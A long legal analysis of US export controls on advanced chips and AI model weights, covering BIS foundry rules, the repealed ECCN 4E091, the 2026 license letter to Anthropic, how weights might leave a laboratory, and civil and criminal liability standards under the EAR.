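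BIS also added a license requirement to section 744.23. A foundry or packager now needs a license to ship an advanced chip under 3A090.a to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

The table shows the ways that remain open to a designer with its offices, headquarters and ultimate parent all in one country.

| Country | Can BIS approve the designer? | Can the designer be "authorized"? | Can a transistor count overcome the presumption? |
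|---|---|---|---|
| Germany or Taiwan | Yes | Yes, but only for 180 days after it applies for approval, once December 31, 2026, has passed | Yes |
| Israel | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No, since November 19, 2026 |
| China | No | No | No, since November 19, 2026 |

Designers with headquarters in Israel can't be authorized because Israel is in neither Group A:1 nor Group A:5. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips, unless BIS has already approved them. None of the 33 companies on the first approved list has its headquarters in Israel. If TSMC makes a data-center chip for an unapproved start-up in Tel Aviv, it now needs a license to ship the chip, even to a customer in Germany.

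The rule is less clear for an Israeli company that designs a camera chip with 5 billion transistors. Israel is in Group D:4, so by National Law Review's description the transistor count would no longer help. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the affected designers are those in places that "face a license requirement" for advanced chips, and in 2023 it exempted Israel from the requirement it imposed on other D:4 countries. A foundry should check with BIS before relying on the transistor count.

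Chinese designers can no longer overcome the presumption, even by proving that a chip has a low transistor count. A foundry now needs a license for a Chinese television maker's 16-nanometer chip, as if the chip were for a data center. Tom's Hardware, relaying Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC had paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it reviewed their compliance. The presumption for 16- and 14-nanometer chips dates from January 2025, although the article presents it as new.

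### What the presumption gains and costs

If the foundry rule had been in force when Sophgo placed its order, TSMC's opinion of its customer would have mattered much less. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorized designer. TSMC would have needed a license unless the transistor count was low enough and either TSMC or an approved packager packaged the chips. To prove a violation, BIS would have needed little more than the node, the designer's address and the packaging records. The rule's presumption makes the foundry bear the risk of not knowing how powerful the chips will be once packaged. Without it, BIS might have had to establish how powerful they were after a factory in China had packaged them.

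Foundries also benefit, because one with an order from Qualcomm can look at the list and go ahead without guessing what a careful competitor would have done. Companies had asked for more detailed guidance, and BIS said it was giving them "objective, bright-line rules". BIS can also check an attestation against the chip later, as it can with the certifications in a license application.

These fixed tests make it easier to establish what the chip is than who the designer is. A shell company in Munich with a hidden parent in Shenzhen would look like an authorized designer. As with any chip seller, it is an open question whether the foundry should have found the parent. The quarterly reports help a little, since BIS can compare the designer's name with intelligence that the foundry doesn't have. Approval helps more, because the government then vets the designer itself instead of relying only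 on the foundry.

The main drawback is that BIS presumes many harmless chips to be dangerous. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, asked for several exemptions in March 2025. The broadest was for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considers unlikely to be useful for training AI models. BIS's worry about combining small dies applies here too, but the association offered to leave chips with high-bandwidth memory or direct connections between dies out of the exemption. With that limit, the exemption would spare many ordinary products at little apparent risk.

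The association also asked BIS to exempt small orders made on multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A batch typically yields a few hundred dies of each design, and the association suggested a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers per end user. That is too few to equip a large data center, although a buyer with several shell companies could place several orders. It also wanted an exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes and gets back after packaging.

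The association's most awkward objection was about timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it ships the silicon. No finished chip exists at that point, so the packager can only describe the planned one. BIS valued these attestations because packagers see the final product, but an attestation to a plan is weaker evidence. It also leaves an honest packager exposed if the customer later changes the design.

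How to count a chip's transistors is also open to dispute. Chipmakers add "dummy" transistors, which do no computing, to keep the chip's layers even during manufacture, and the association asked BIS to exclude them. BIS's formula uses the area of the die and the number of transistors the node could fit in it, so on its face it counts dummy transistors and treats any space the designer left empty as if it were filled.

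BIS expected the cost to be limited because designers in Taiwan and the allied countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. That was reasonable in 2025, when a small designer elsewhere could still rely on a transistor count. Small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of these routes, according to an article in the South Korean trade daily Electronic Times (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). 이 writes that BIS wants to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI chip into parts below the limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

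An honest start-up in Singapore that designs a hearing-aid chip must now apply for approval, and it has no long history of buying advanced chips to show the committee. Approval could take a long time. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that eight more months would bring 75 more requests for its opinion but only 20 more approved designers. These figures estimate paperwork and are not an approval rate, but they give little reason to think BIS expected to approve most applicants quickly.

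In 2025, BIS assured designers that a refusal would not trigger any new license requirement. This now helps the start-up in Singapore little, because without approval its foundry can't overcome the presumption. BIS could have kept the transistor-count routes open for very small chips that can't be combined, much as the association had proposed, and still blocked the split AI chips it was worried about.

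## What duties apply to model weights?

BIS controls advanced chips largely because of the AI models that people train on them. Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the accompanying code and enough computing power can run the model, and can more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks, for example. The EAR also controlled the weights themselves for 22 months, until the Remote Access Rule removed that control.

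### The short life of ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created the only direct American control on weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual calculations). Later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task, counted toward the total, but collecting and selecting the data did not. The bureau used this total as a rough measure of a model's capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

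An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At that speed, one chip would take about 3,200 years to reach ECCN 4E091's threshold, and 10,000 chips would take about four months. The 758 H100s that exceed the Remote Access Rule's threshold would take more than four years. ECCN 4E091 therefore covered only the very largest models, while the new rule on data centers also affects customers who rent far too few chips to train one.

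A company needed a license to send such weights to any country unless an exception applied. BIS expected to approve applications for 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse most others. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of those 18 places could receive weights without a license anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5 if they took specified security measures.

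BIS left out "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It judged that the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for now. It also let developers train published weights further, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of what it would take to match the best published model, whichever was higher. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, because nobody has a reason to steal a model worse than one they can download.

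Under that last exemption, the control would have covered fewer models whenever someone published a stronger one. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which had just topped a major coding leaderboard, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. A release like that could have exempted many American models.

A foreign direct product rule extended ECCN 4E091 to weights trained abroad on chips under BIS jurisdiction. BIS treated the chips as a major component of the "plant" that produced the weights. A French laboratory that trained a large enough model in Norway on Nvidia chips would have needed an American license to send the weights to a Brazilian company, even if no American took part. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other chips would not have removed the license requirement.

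BIS also expected cloud providers to ask customers about their export plans. Suppose a provider in Ohio supplies the computing power to train such a model for the Delaware subsidiary of an Indian company. Giving the weights to the subsidiary is not an export, but the subsidiary could then send them to its parent. Under red flag 28, the provider was supposed to ask whether the subsidiary intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the subsidiary to get one. The subsidiary's ownership alone raised this red flag, and BIS warned that a provider that didn't take these steps might have aided a violation. The duty was light, because the provider did not have to check where the files went after the customer answered.

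The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in the Remote Access Rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so nobody knows how its duties on developers and cloud providers would have worked in practice. According to Holland & Knight, the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule covers ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights, and the license exception. Mondaq reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress.

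### What still applies

Unpublished weights have no control-list entry of their own, so the same rules apply to them as to other unlisted items. A developer needs a license to send them if it knows the recipient will use them for weapons of mass destruction, or for military intelligence in certain countries. It also generally needs one to send them to a company on the Entity List or to a heavily embargoed country such as Iran. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a particular developer by letter.

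Most other transfers need no license. A laboratory in San Francisco needs a license to send a single H200 chip to a games company in Shenzhen, but it can generally send the same company the weights of a model it trained on 100,000 of those chips without one.

Published software and technology fall outside the EAR. Under section 734.7, material is published if it has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. A developer that posts its weights online for anyone to copy therefore needs no license, even if a Chinese military laboratory downloads them. Giving the weights to 200 researchers under a confidentiality agreement does not count as publication, because the agreement restricts further distribution.

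Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion with the constitutional protection of free access to information, and suggests that the exclusion might cover Anthropic's closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That argument is weak for the models' weights, because the public could only send prompts to the models and never had the files.

### Software, technology or neither?

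The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control commodities, software and technology, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over weights only if they are one of these. In 2025 BIS resolved the question for the largest models by listing their weights as technology under entry 4E091, where the "E" stands for technology. But in the same document it described AI models as "software programs". That entry is now gone, so lawyers have to go back to the general definitions.

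Giving someone access to model weights is probably a release of technology, according to a Harvard Law Review essay that quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calling the weights "the actual technology item itself". But the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that technology under the EAR must be "required" for the development, production or use of some item. An engine's blueprint meets this test because a manufacturer needs it to build the engine. Weights fit the test less easily because, together with the model's architecture, they are the working product rather than instructions for making one.

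Model weights are numbers that a program's instructions use, not instructions themselves, so they may not count as software even if they seem closer to it than to technology. A developer could argue that they are neither, which would leave BIS with nothing to control. BIS is unlikely to accept that argument because it has already listed weights once, but a court might have to decide.

The answer matters most inside the United States, where showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The EAR exempt object code from this rule. Object code is the form of a program that a computer executes and people can hardly read.

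| If unpublished weights are | Sending them abroad | Giving them to a foreign employee in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Export | Deemed export |
| Software, treated as object code | Export | Not an export |
| Neither | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

### Orders, licenses and bills in 2026

The Commerce Department came closest to restoring a duty on weights in June 2026. In a letter dated June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or foreign person, including deemed exports. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

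The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and the EAR's provision on military intelligence. It was an "is informed" letter, so the license requirement applied regardless of what Anthropic knew about its users. A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported the end of the controls on June 30 in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) noted in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate".

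Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". Most objections concern customers who only send prompts, because BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. They are weaker against a requirement for the weights, because sending a file abroad is an ordinary export if the file is technology or software. Another objection applies to both prompts and weights. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner.

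Mondaq suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds that every developer can read, and place it in a holding category for items it has not yet classified. BIS had not done so by early December.

One condition on model weights remains in force, the certification that licenses for H200-class chips require. It concerns models that customers in China train on American chips, and BIS could punish a false certification without proving a military purpose.

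The main bills before Congress would not restore a license requirement for American weights:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House proposal from April 2026, would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models through improper queries. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes possible sanctions against the copiers, not the developers they copied from.
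- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to controlled equipment that could pose a serious risk, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.
- The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents. Lau and colleagues give a maximum penalty of $1 million per day for noncompliance, and mention no need to prove intent.

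In late November, lawmakers were focusing on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add stricter chip controls to the annual defense bill.

### Why the checks on chip buyers don't carry over

A chip seller can question the buyer and look up the delivery address, and customs officers can open the crate. Stolen model weights are harder to notice than a stolen server, because copying them leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the whole file could leave the country in about 27 minutes.

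Mistakes also do more damage with model weights than with chips. If checks miss one illegal buyer in a hundred, a chip distributor lets the group get about 1 percent of the chips it wanted, while a model developer loses the whole model to one thief, who can copy it for the other ninety-nine. BIS similarly warned in 2025 that a single diversion could be hard to contain.

Most red flags for chips concern a customer, but developers of closed models rarely sell their weights. The most likely foreign recipient is an intruder or a disloyal employee, who would not submit an end-user certificate. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes export law as built around separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, but a thief takes the weights without the developer's consent.

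Customers can also copy much of what a model does without its weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Just Security treats a model's outputs as a security problem that would remain however strictly the government controlled weights.

### Four ways for weights to leave a laboratory

Suppose an American-owned laboratory in San Francisco has an unpublished model that it trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that BIS is right that weights are technology. BIS does not seem to have explained who is liable if an employee secretly uploads the weights or a thief takes them, so the answers depend on the general meaning of "export."

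**A transfer to a foreign affiliate.** The laboratory copies the weights to its subsidiary in Singapore. This is an export, even though the file stays within the corporate group. Under ECCN 4E091, the laboratory could have used the license exception because the subsidiary's parent is American. If the Singapore site had lacked the required security, the laboratory would have been strictly liable for an unlicensed export, had BIS enforced the rule. Today it normally needs no license, but it would need one if it knew that the subsidiary was going to supply the weights to, for example, a Chinese military intelligence unit. A parent company that negotiated such a contract could hardly deny knowing about it. The end-use control does not cover a parent that carelessly failed to read its subsidiary's contracts.

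**Access by a foreign employee.** If an engineer from India, working in San Francisco on a visa, opens the weights to fix a fault, the laboratory has probably made a deemed export to India, even though nothing has left the building. There would probably be no release if she only typed prompts into the model or had a password she never used. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS statement that "potential access" does not count as a release.

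Even under ECCN 4E091, the laboratory would not have needed a license for her, because BIS exempted employees of companies based in the United States or the listed allied countries. It doesn't need one today either, unless an end-use control or a letter like Anthropic's applies. Under such a letter, a laboratory that forgot to check an engineer's citizenship could be strictly liable. Without such a letter, the government would have to show that the laboratory knew of a forbidden use, not just that it failed to vet her.

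**An employee's upload to an overseas server.** If an engineer, as part of his job, backs up the weights to a storage account without noticing that its servers are in Frankfurt, the laboratory is the exporter. His mistake would not have been a defense under ECCN 4E091, which applied regardless of what the exporter knew. Proper encryption might have been a defense, because the EAR do not treat sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to certain standards and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country or Russia. Today, a backup in Germany does not need a license.

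The result is different if the engineer secretly copies the weights to a private account so he can sell them to a company in Shenzhen. He is then the exporter and is acting against his employer. The government would have trouble treating his act as the laboratory's, even under a strict rule. If the laboratory had no system to detect large uploads, it was negligent at most. The case against it would be stronger if managers saw the upload begin, knew that the buyer was on the Entity List, and let the upload finish.

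If an intruder in another country uses a stolen password to copy a laboratory's model weights, the intruder has exported them, not the laboratory. This holds even under strict liability, which relieves the government of proving fault but still requires proof that the accused did the forbidden act. Negligent security does not make the laboratory the exporter. Even knowing that its security was weak is different from knowing about a particular theft.

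The case is harder if a laboratory accidentally leaves the weights on an open web server and someone in Tehran downloads them. The government could argue that the laboratory's server sent the file to Iran. The laboratory might reply that it had published the weights, but that defense is uncertain because it never meant to offer them to the public.

### Would a security duty work better?

The government could instead require developers to protect their weights, wherever the weights are stored. BIS took a step in this direction in 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that companies using the license exception for weights had to store them in a facility that met baseline security requirements. But this condition applied to recipients, so the laboratory in San Francisco could have sent its weights to a secure site in Singapore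 while keeping the original on a badly protected server at home.

A security duty could require developers to limit who can copy the weights, record every copy and restrict how fast data can leave the system. At 1 megabyte per second, a 2-terabyte file would take 23 days to leave instead of 27 minutes, which gives the developer more time to notice. An inspector could check these measures before any theft, and the government could penalize a developer for a missing control without proving who stole the weights or what the developer knew. Developers already have a commercial reason to protect an expensive model, but they wouldn't suffer all the harm if a foreign military got it, so they may spend too little on security.

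Congress would probably have to create a duty to secure model weights. BIS's powers concern exports, reexports and transfers, and storing weights on a server in San Francisco is none of these. BIS often attaches security conditions to licenses, but these don't apply to a developer that doesn't need a license. The audits and daily penalties in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act could serve as a model if Congress added the security of weights to what auditors check.

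It is harder to decide how much security to require. A foreign intelligence service may get past even a careful laboratory, and after a theft every gap looks obvious. Detailed requirements would make it clearer what a laboratory has to do but could soon be out of date, while a duty of "reasonable" security would leave it unsure how much is enough. Penalizing laboratories for the theft itself would also give them a reason to hide thefts or not look for them. Congress could avoid this by penalizing them for missing safeguards and late reports, but not for losing the weights.

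Another objection is that the weights may not be worth protecting for long. Mondaq reports that government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If a rival can download an equally good model half a year later, a costly security system delays that rival by only a few months. Those months may matter a great deal for a model with new cyberattack capabilities, but much less for an older one. Congress could adopt the exemption in ECCN 4E091 for closed models that are weaker than the best published one, so that the duty would end once a published model surpassed the closed one.

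## Can a company be liable without fault?

A company can be civilly liable without fault if it breaks a rule that applies regardless of what it knew. For example, a distributor that sends AI chips to a local firm in Malaysia without a license has violated the EAR even if it made every reasonable check. Criminal punishment requires willfulness. Some license requirements depend on "knowledge", including the one for data centers that serve Chinese companies. A careless seller has not breached such a requirement unless BIS can prove or presume that knowledge.

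### Civil and criminal penalties

Congress set both kinds of penalty in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and they are codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4819.

| | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | None stated | Willfulness |
| Maximum fine per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million |
| Other consequences | Loss of licenses; a ban on exporting | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals; forfeiture of the goods and proceeds; a ban on exporting for up to 10 years |
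| Who decides | The Commerce Department, subject to review in court | A federal court |

The $374,474 in the table is the $300,000 Congress originally set, adjusted for inflation in the Department of Commerce's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept officials from producing the inflation data for the annual update, according to White House budget director Russell Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026). Bills before Congress could raise the fines, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

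For large sales, the civil fine can be much bigger than the criminal one. If a company illegally sells $10 million of servers, the maximum civil fine is $20 million, twenty times the maximum criminal fine in the same section. A general sentencing law lets courts impose a higher criminal fine, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. Executives have more reason to fear criminal charges because of the prison term.

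BIS (2016) notes that it can bring civil cases in far more situations than prosecutors can bring criminal ones, because it need not show willful intent. Its *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings* describes the process. BIS sends the company a charging letter, and the company has 30 days to answer and ask for a hearing. If it does not answer, an administrative law judge treats the alleged facts as true. The judge recommends a decision, and the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS affirms, modifies or vacates it.

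### Which violations require knowledge?

Section 764.2 of the EAR, part of BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, lists the violations.

| Paragraph | Violation | State of mind in the text |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Doing what the EAR forbid, or failing to do what they require | None, unless the underlying rule has one |
| (b) | Causing, aiding, abetting or permitting a violation | None |
| (c) | Soliciting or attempting a violation | None, though courts have treated attempts as needing knowledge or intent |
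| (d) | Conspiring to bring about a violation | None, though people can hardly conspire by accident |
| (e) | Dealing in an item connected with a violation | **Knowledge** of the violation |
| (g)(1) | Making a false statement or concealing a material fact | None |
| (g)(2) | Failing to tell BIS that an earlier statement is no longer accurate | Information that would alert a "reasonably prudent person" |
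| (h) | Acting to evade the rules | Intent to evade |
| (i) | Breaking a reporting or recordkeeping requirement | None |
| (j) | Altering a license or export document without permission | None |
| (k) | Breaching a denial order, which bars a named party from trade under the EAR | None |

Most cases against sellers start with paragraph (a). It has no state-of-mind requirement of its own because a company can breach it only by breaching another rule, so BIS has to prove knowledge only if that other rule requires it.

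### Iran Air's signal generators

The main judicial authority for civil liability without fault is *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In August 1985 Iran Air ordered three signal generators, which are used to test aircraft communications equipment, among other things, from the German branch of the American manufacturer Fluke. The order asked for delivery to Frankfurt airport, for forwarding to Tehran. Fluke Germany had none in stock and obtained them from the United States through its Dutch affiliate. The invoices between the Fluke companies carried a warning that the goods were licensed only for Germany, but the invoice Fluke Germany gave Iran Air did not. The airline flew the generators to Iran without the American license it needed.

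Five years later the Commerce Department charged Iran Air with causing an unlicensed reexport. An administrative law judge dismissed the case because the department had not shown that the airline acted knowingly. The Under Secretary sent the case back twice, and each time the judge stood by his ruling. The Under Secretary then imposed the maximum fine, $100,000, and suspended the airline's export privileges.

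The law at the time made "knowing" violations a crime and "willful" ones a more serious crime. It authorized civil penalties in a separate subsection that mentioned no state of mind. Iran Air argued that the word "knowingly", in a subsection headed "In general", also applied to the civil penalties. The court found the text and its history unclear, so it asked only whether the department's reading was reasonable, and decided that it was. Congress often combines criminal penalties for deliberate violations with civil penalties for all violations, and it had let the department define violations by regulation and vary the penalty with the violator's "culpability". The department had also deleted "knowingly" from its own regulation in 1980.

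The court ruled against the airline on liability but sent the penalty back for a reasoned decision, because the Under Secretary had given no reason for choosing the maximum. The judge who heard the evidence had thought the mistakes deserved at most a warning. The court also noted that the department did not appear to have charged any of the Fluke companies.

The reexport rule in the case barred anyone from reexporting the goods without a license. It also barred anyone from exporting them from the United States "with the knowledge" that someone would reexport them. Iran Air moved the goods to Tehran, so it was liable under the first prohibition regardless of what it knew. Fluke's American company would have breached the second only if it had known the goods would be reexported to Tehran. The two kinds of control for AI chips likewise make some sellers liable regardless of knowledge and others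 only if they have it.

### Would the case come out the same way today?

The court in *Iran Air* relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Reed Smith's *Regulatory enforcement after Loper Bright* describes how the D.C. Circuit then refused to defer to another department's strict reading of a statute. A chip seller could therefore argue that *Iran Air* rests on a method courts no longer use.

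The argument that civil liability requires fault would probably fail for unlicensed shipments. The 2018 Act omits the wording the court relied on in *Iran Air*, but its opening subsection lists unlawful acts without a general "knowingly" requirement, and "willfully" appears only in the subsection on crimes. The Secretary of Commerce may impose a civil penalty for "each violation". The violator's culpability remains a factor in setting the amount, which makes most sense if violators can be culpable to different degrees. Because the text itself supports liability without fault, a court reading it afresh would have less need to defer to anyone else's interpretation.

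*Iran Air* is a weaker guide to cases of deception. The airline knew that the goods were going to Tehran. It was unaware either that they were American or that they needed a license (the judge never specified which). The court therefore did not have to decide whether the department could penalize a company that a forger had fooled about the destination. The present statute makes no exception for such a company, so its best argument is for a smaller penalty.

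### What makes a violation willful?

In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about a man who sold guns without a license, the Supreme Court held that a person acts willfully if he knows his conduct is unlawful, even if he does not know which law he is breaking. A federal appeals court applied the same test to trade with Iran in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010) and held that the defendant did not have to know about the specific licensing requirement.

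An export manager who sends servers to Shanghai, wrongly believing that they need no license, has not acted willfully. Under the older law, she might still have committed a crime. In *Iran Air*, the D.C. Circuit mentioned a 1992 decision, *United States v. Shetterly*, in which another court upheld a conviction for "knowingly" exporting a controlled item without a license, whether or not the exporter knew he needed one. The 2018 Act has no separate crime of knowing violation, so prosecutors who use it must now show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal.

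Prosecutors usually have to infer that a defendant knew her conduct was unlawful. If a manager relabels servers as spare parts, or asks a buyer to put a friend's company on the invoice after a lawyer has warned her, that is good evidence that she knew, because people seldom hide conduct they think is lawful. Poor diligence is much weaker evidence. A manager who never researched the buyer may just have been lazy, and prosecutors have to prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt.

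### The same order, sold twice

Suppose the distributor in Texas sells $10 million of AI servers to a locally owned data center in Malaysia in December 2026, and fills an identical order from a Japanese-owned data center in Osaka. The Osaka site already rents 15 million TPP to a company from Beijing. The distributor has no license for either sale.

The Malaysian sale breaches a destination control. BIS has to prove what the servers were, where they went and that nobody had a license for them. The Osaka sale comes under the end-use control on data centers, so it needed a license only if the distributor had "knowledge" of the Beijing company's rental when it shipped.

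| What happened at the distributor | Malaysia | Osaka |
|---|---|---|
| It checked carefully, but forged papers showed an American parent company (Malaysia) or left out the Beijing customer (Osaka) | Civil violation | No violation |
| It never asked about ownership or customers | Civil violation | Disputed |
| The data center refused to answer, and the distributor shipped anyway | Civil violation | Civil violation, because BIS presumes knowledge |
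| The sales manager knew the facts but thought no license was necessary | Civil violation | Civil violation |
| She also knew that the sale was illegal | Civil violation and crime | Civil violation and crime |

The top row shows how differently the law treats two equally careful sellers. The Malaysian buyer would have been exempt from the license requirement if it had an American parent. The parent did not exist, so the distributor needed a license even though its mistake was honest. In Osaka, an equally good forgery means the distributor lacked knowledge, so it needed no license.

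It is unclear whether the distributor is liable if it never questions the Osaka operator, because BIS's presumption of knowledge may not apply in that case. If a court decided that it doesn't, and BIS had no other evidence of knowledge, the distributor would escape liability because it was careless. Carelessness would not protect the distributor in Malaysia.

American sanctions law has a rule between the two. Under the Treasury Department's rules on Iran, a company may not export to a third country with "knowledge or reason to know" that the goods are intended specifically for Iran. Steptoe's *Epsilon Electronics* explains that this is not strict liability, and that an exporter who reasonably could not have known has a defense. Under that test, the forged customer list in Osaka would protect the distributor, but the distributor might be liable if it had failed to ask.

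BIS charges the two kinds of violation separately. Mondaq reports that in an August settlement over machine parts for Russia, BIS charged an Ohio manufacturer under paragraph (a) for eight unlicensed shipments, and under paragraph (e) for only two later shipments, made after a bank had refused the customer's payments.

### Liability for helping someone else's violation

BIS might try to avoid the knowledge requirement in the Osaka case by charging the distributor with aiding the operator. If the operator knowingly uses the new servers for the Beijing company without a license, the operator commits its own violation, and the distributor supplied the equipment. Paragraph (b) forbids aiding a violation and mentions no state of mind.

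FedEx challenged BIS's strict reading of that paragraph and lost. In *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that BIS had not exceeded its powers, citing the text, the court's own precedents and the deference it owes the executive branch on national security. According to JD Supra, those precedents included *Iran Air*, which was relevant because it had accepted strict liability for causing a violation, and the regulation lists "cause" alongside "aid" and "abet".

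FedEx chose a difficult way to sue, because it was not appealing a particular penalty and had to show that BIS had clearly departed from the statute. A court might defer less to BIS if a company appealed a fine. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that one of the three judges agreed only with the result.

Two years later the same court rejected strict liability for aiding violations of other statutes. The Department of Agriculture had fined Amazon $1 million because foreign sellers used its warehouses to import banned plant and animal products. The D.C. Circuit (2024) set the fine aside because civil liability for aiding and abetting generally requires conscious participation in another's wrongdoing. Chip sellers and freight companies will cite that decision. BIS can answer that export controls concern national security and that the court has already ruled on the 2018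 Act.

The distributor has a further argument that FedEx did not need. If BIS could penalize any unknowing supplier for aiding the operator, the knowledge requirement in the data-center rule would protect almost no seller. A court would be reluctant to let a general provision on aiding override that requirement when BIS wrote it into the specific rule.

### How carelessness affects the penalty

Negligence matters most after BIS has established a violation. According to BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, its Office of Export Enforcement often takes no action or sends a warning letter when a violation involves "no more than simple negligence or carelessness" and there are no aggravating factors. The office may also send a warning letter if a violation may have occurred and the company does not seem to be exercising due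 diligence. The letter carries no fine, but BIS can count it against the company in a later case.

If BIS does want a fine, it asks whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company reported itself. For each $10 million sale, the statutory maximum is the greater of $374,474 and 2 × $10 million, so it is $20 million. BIS's starting points, called base penalties, are then:

| | The company disclosed it | The company did not disclose it |
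|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $5 million (half the value of the sale) | Up to $10 million (the value of the sale) |
| Egregious | Up to $10 million (half the statutory maximum) | Up to $20 million (the statutory maximum) |

The range for one violation is therefore zero to $20 million. The director of the enforcement office decides whether the case is egregious, based mainly on how willful or reckless the company was, how aware it was of the conduct, and how much harm the violation did or could have done. Suppose the Malaysian sale happened because a clerk used a list of countries from October, and the buyer is an honest company renting computing power to local hospitals. BIS would have little reason to call that egregious. It might do so if the clerk had twice told his manager that the list was out of date, or if the servers had gone on to a Chinese military laboratory.

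BIS considers several degrees of carelessness when it sets a fine. Recklessness and gross negligence, which it describes as failing to exercise "a minimal degree of caution or care", are aggravating factors. BIS also asks whether the company would have known what was happening if it had used "reasonable due diligence". This is an ordinary negligence test, but BIS states that the aggravating factors do not change the EAR's definition of knowledge. BIS can therefore use the test to raise a fine for the Malaysian sale, but not to prove that the distributor "knew" about the Beijing customer in Osaka.

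The Osaka distributor therefore tends to face either no fine or a heavy one. It owes no fine for the sale unless it had knowledge. If BIS proves that it did, the same evidence shows the company's awareness, which is much of what BIS needs to call the case egregious. Penalties for the Malaysian sale can rise more gradually with fault.

BIS then adjusts the base penalty for the circumstances:

- A good compliance program counts in the company's favor, especially if it uncovered the problem. An inadequate one can count against it.
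- BIS gives credit for remedial steps such as stopping shipments at once, finding the cause and retraining staff.
- It also gives credit for exceptional cooperation, for instance when a company hands over records from abroad or helps BIS investigate someone else.
- If BIS would probably have granted a license, the penalty can fall. That would help the distributor whose Malaysian buyer was serving hospitals.

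BIS attaches no percentages to these factors, so the distributor can calculate the range of the fine but not the exact amount. BIS can adjust the fine above or below the base penalty, but not above the statutory maximum. In serious cases it can also ban a company from exporting, which may hurt a chip distributor more than a fine. In milder cases it can suspend the fine, or agree to a settlement that requires training and a suspended ban but no payment.

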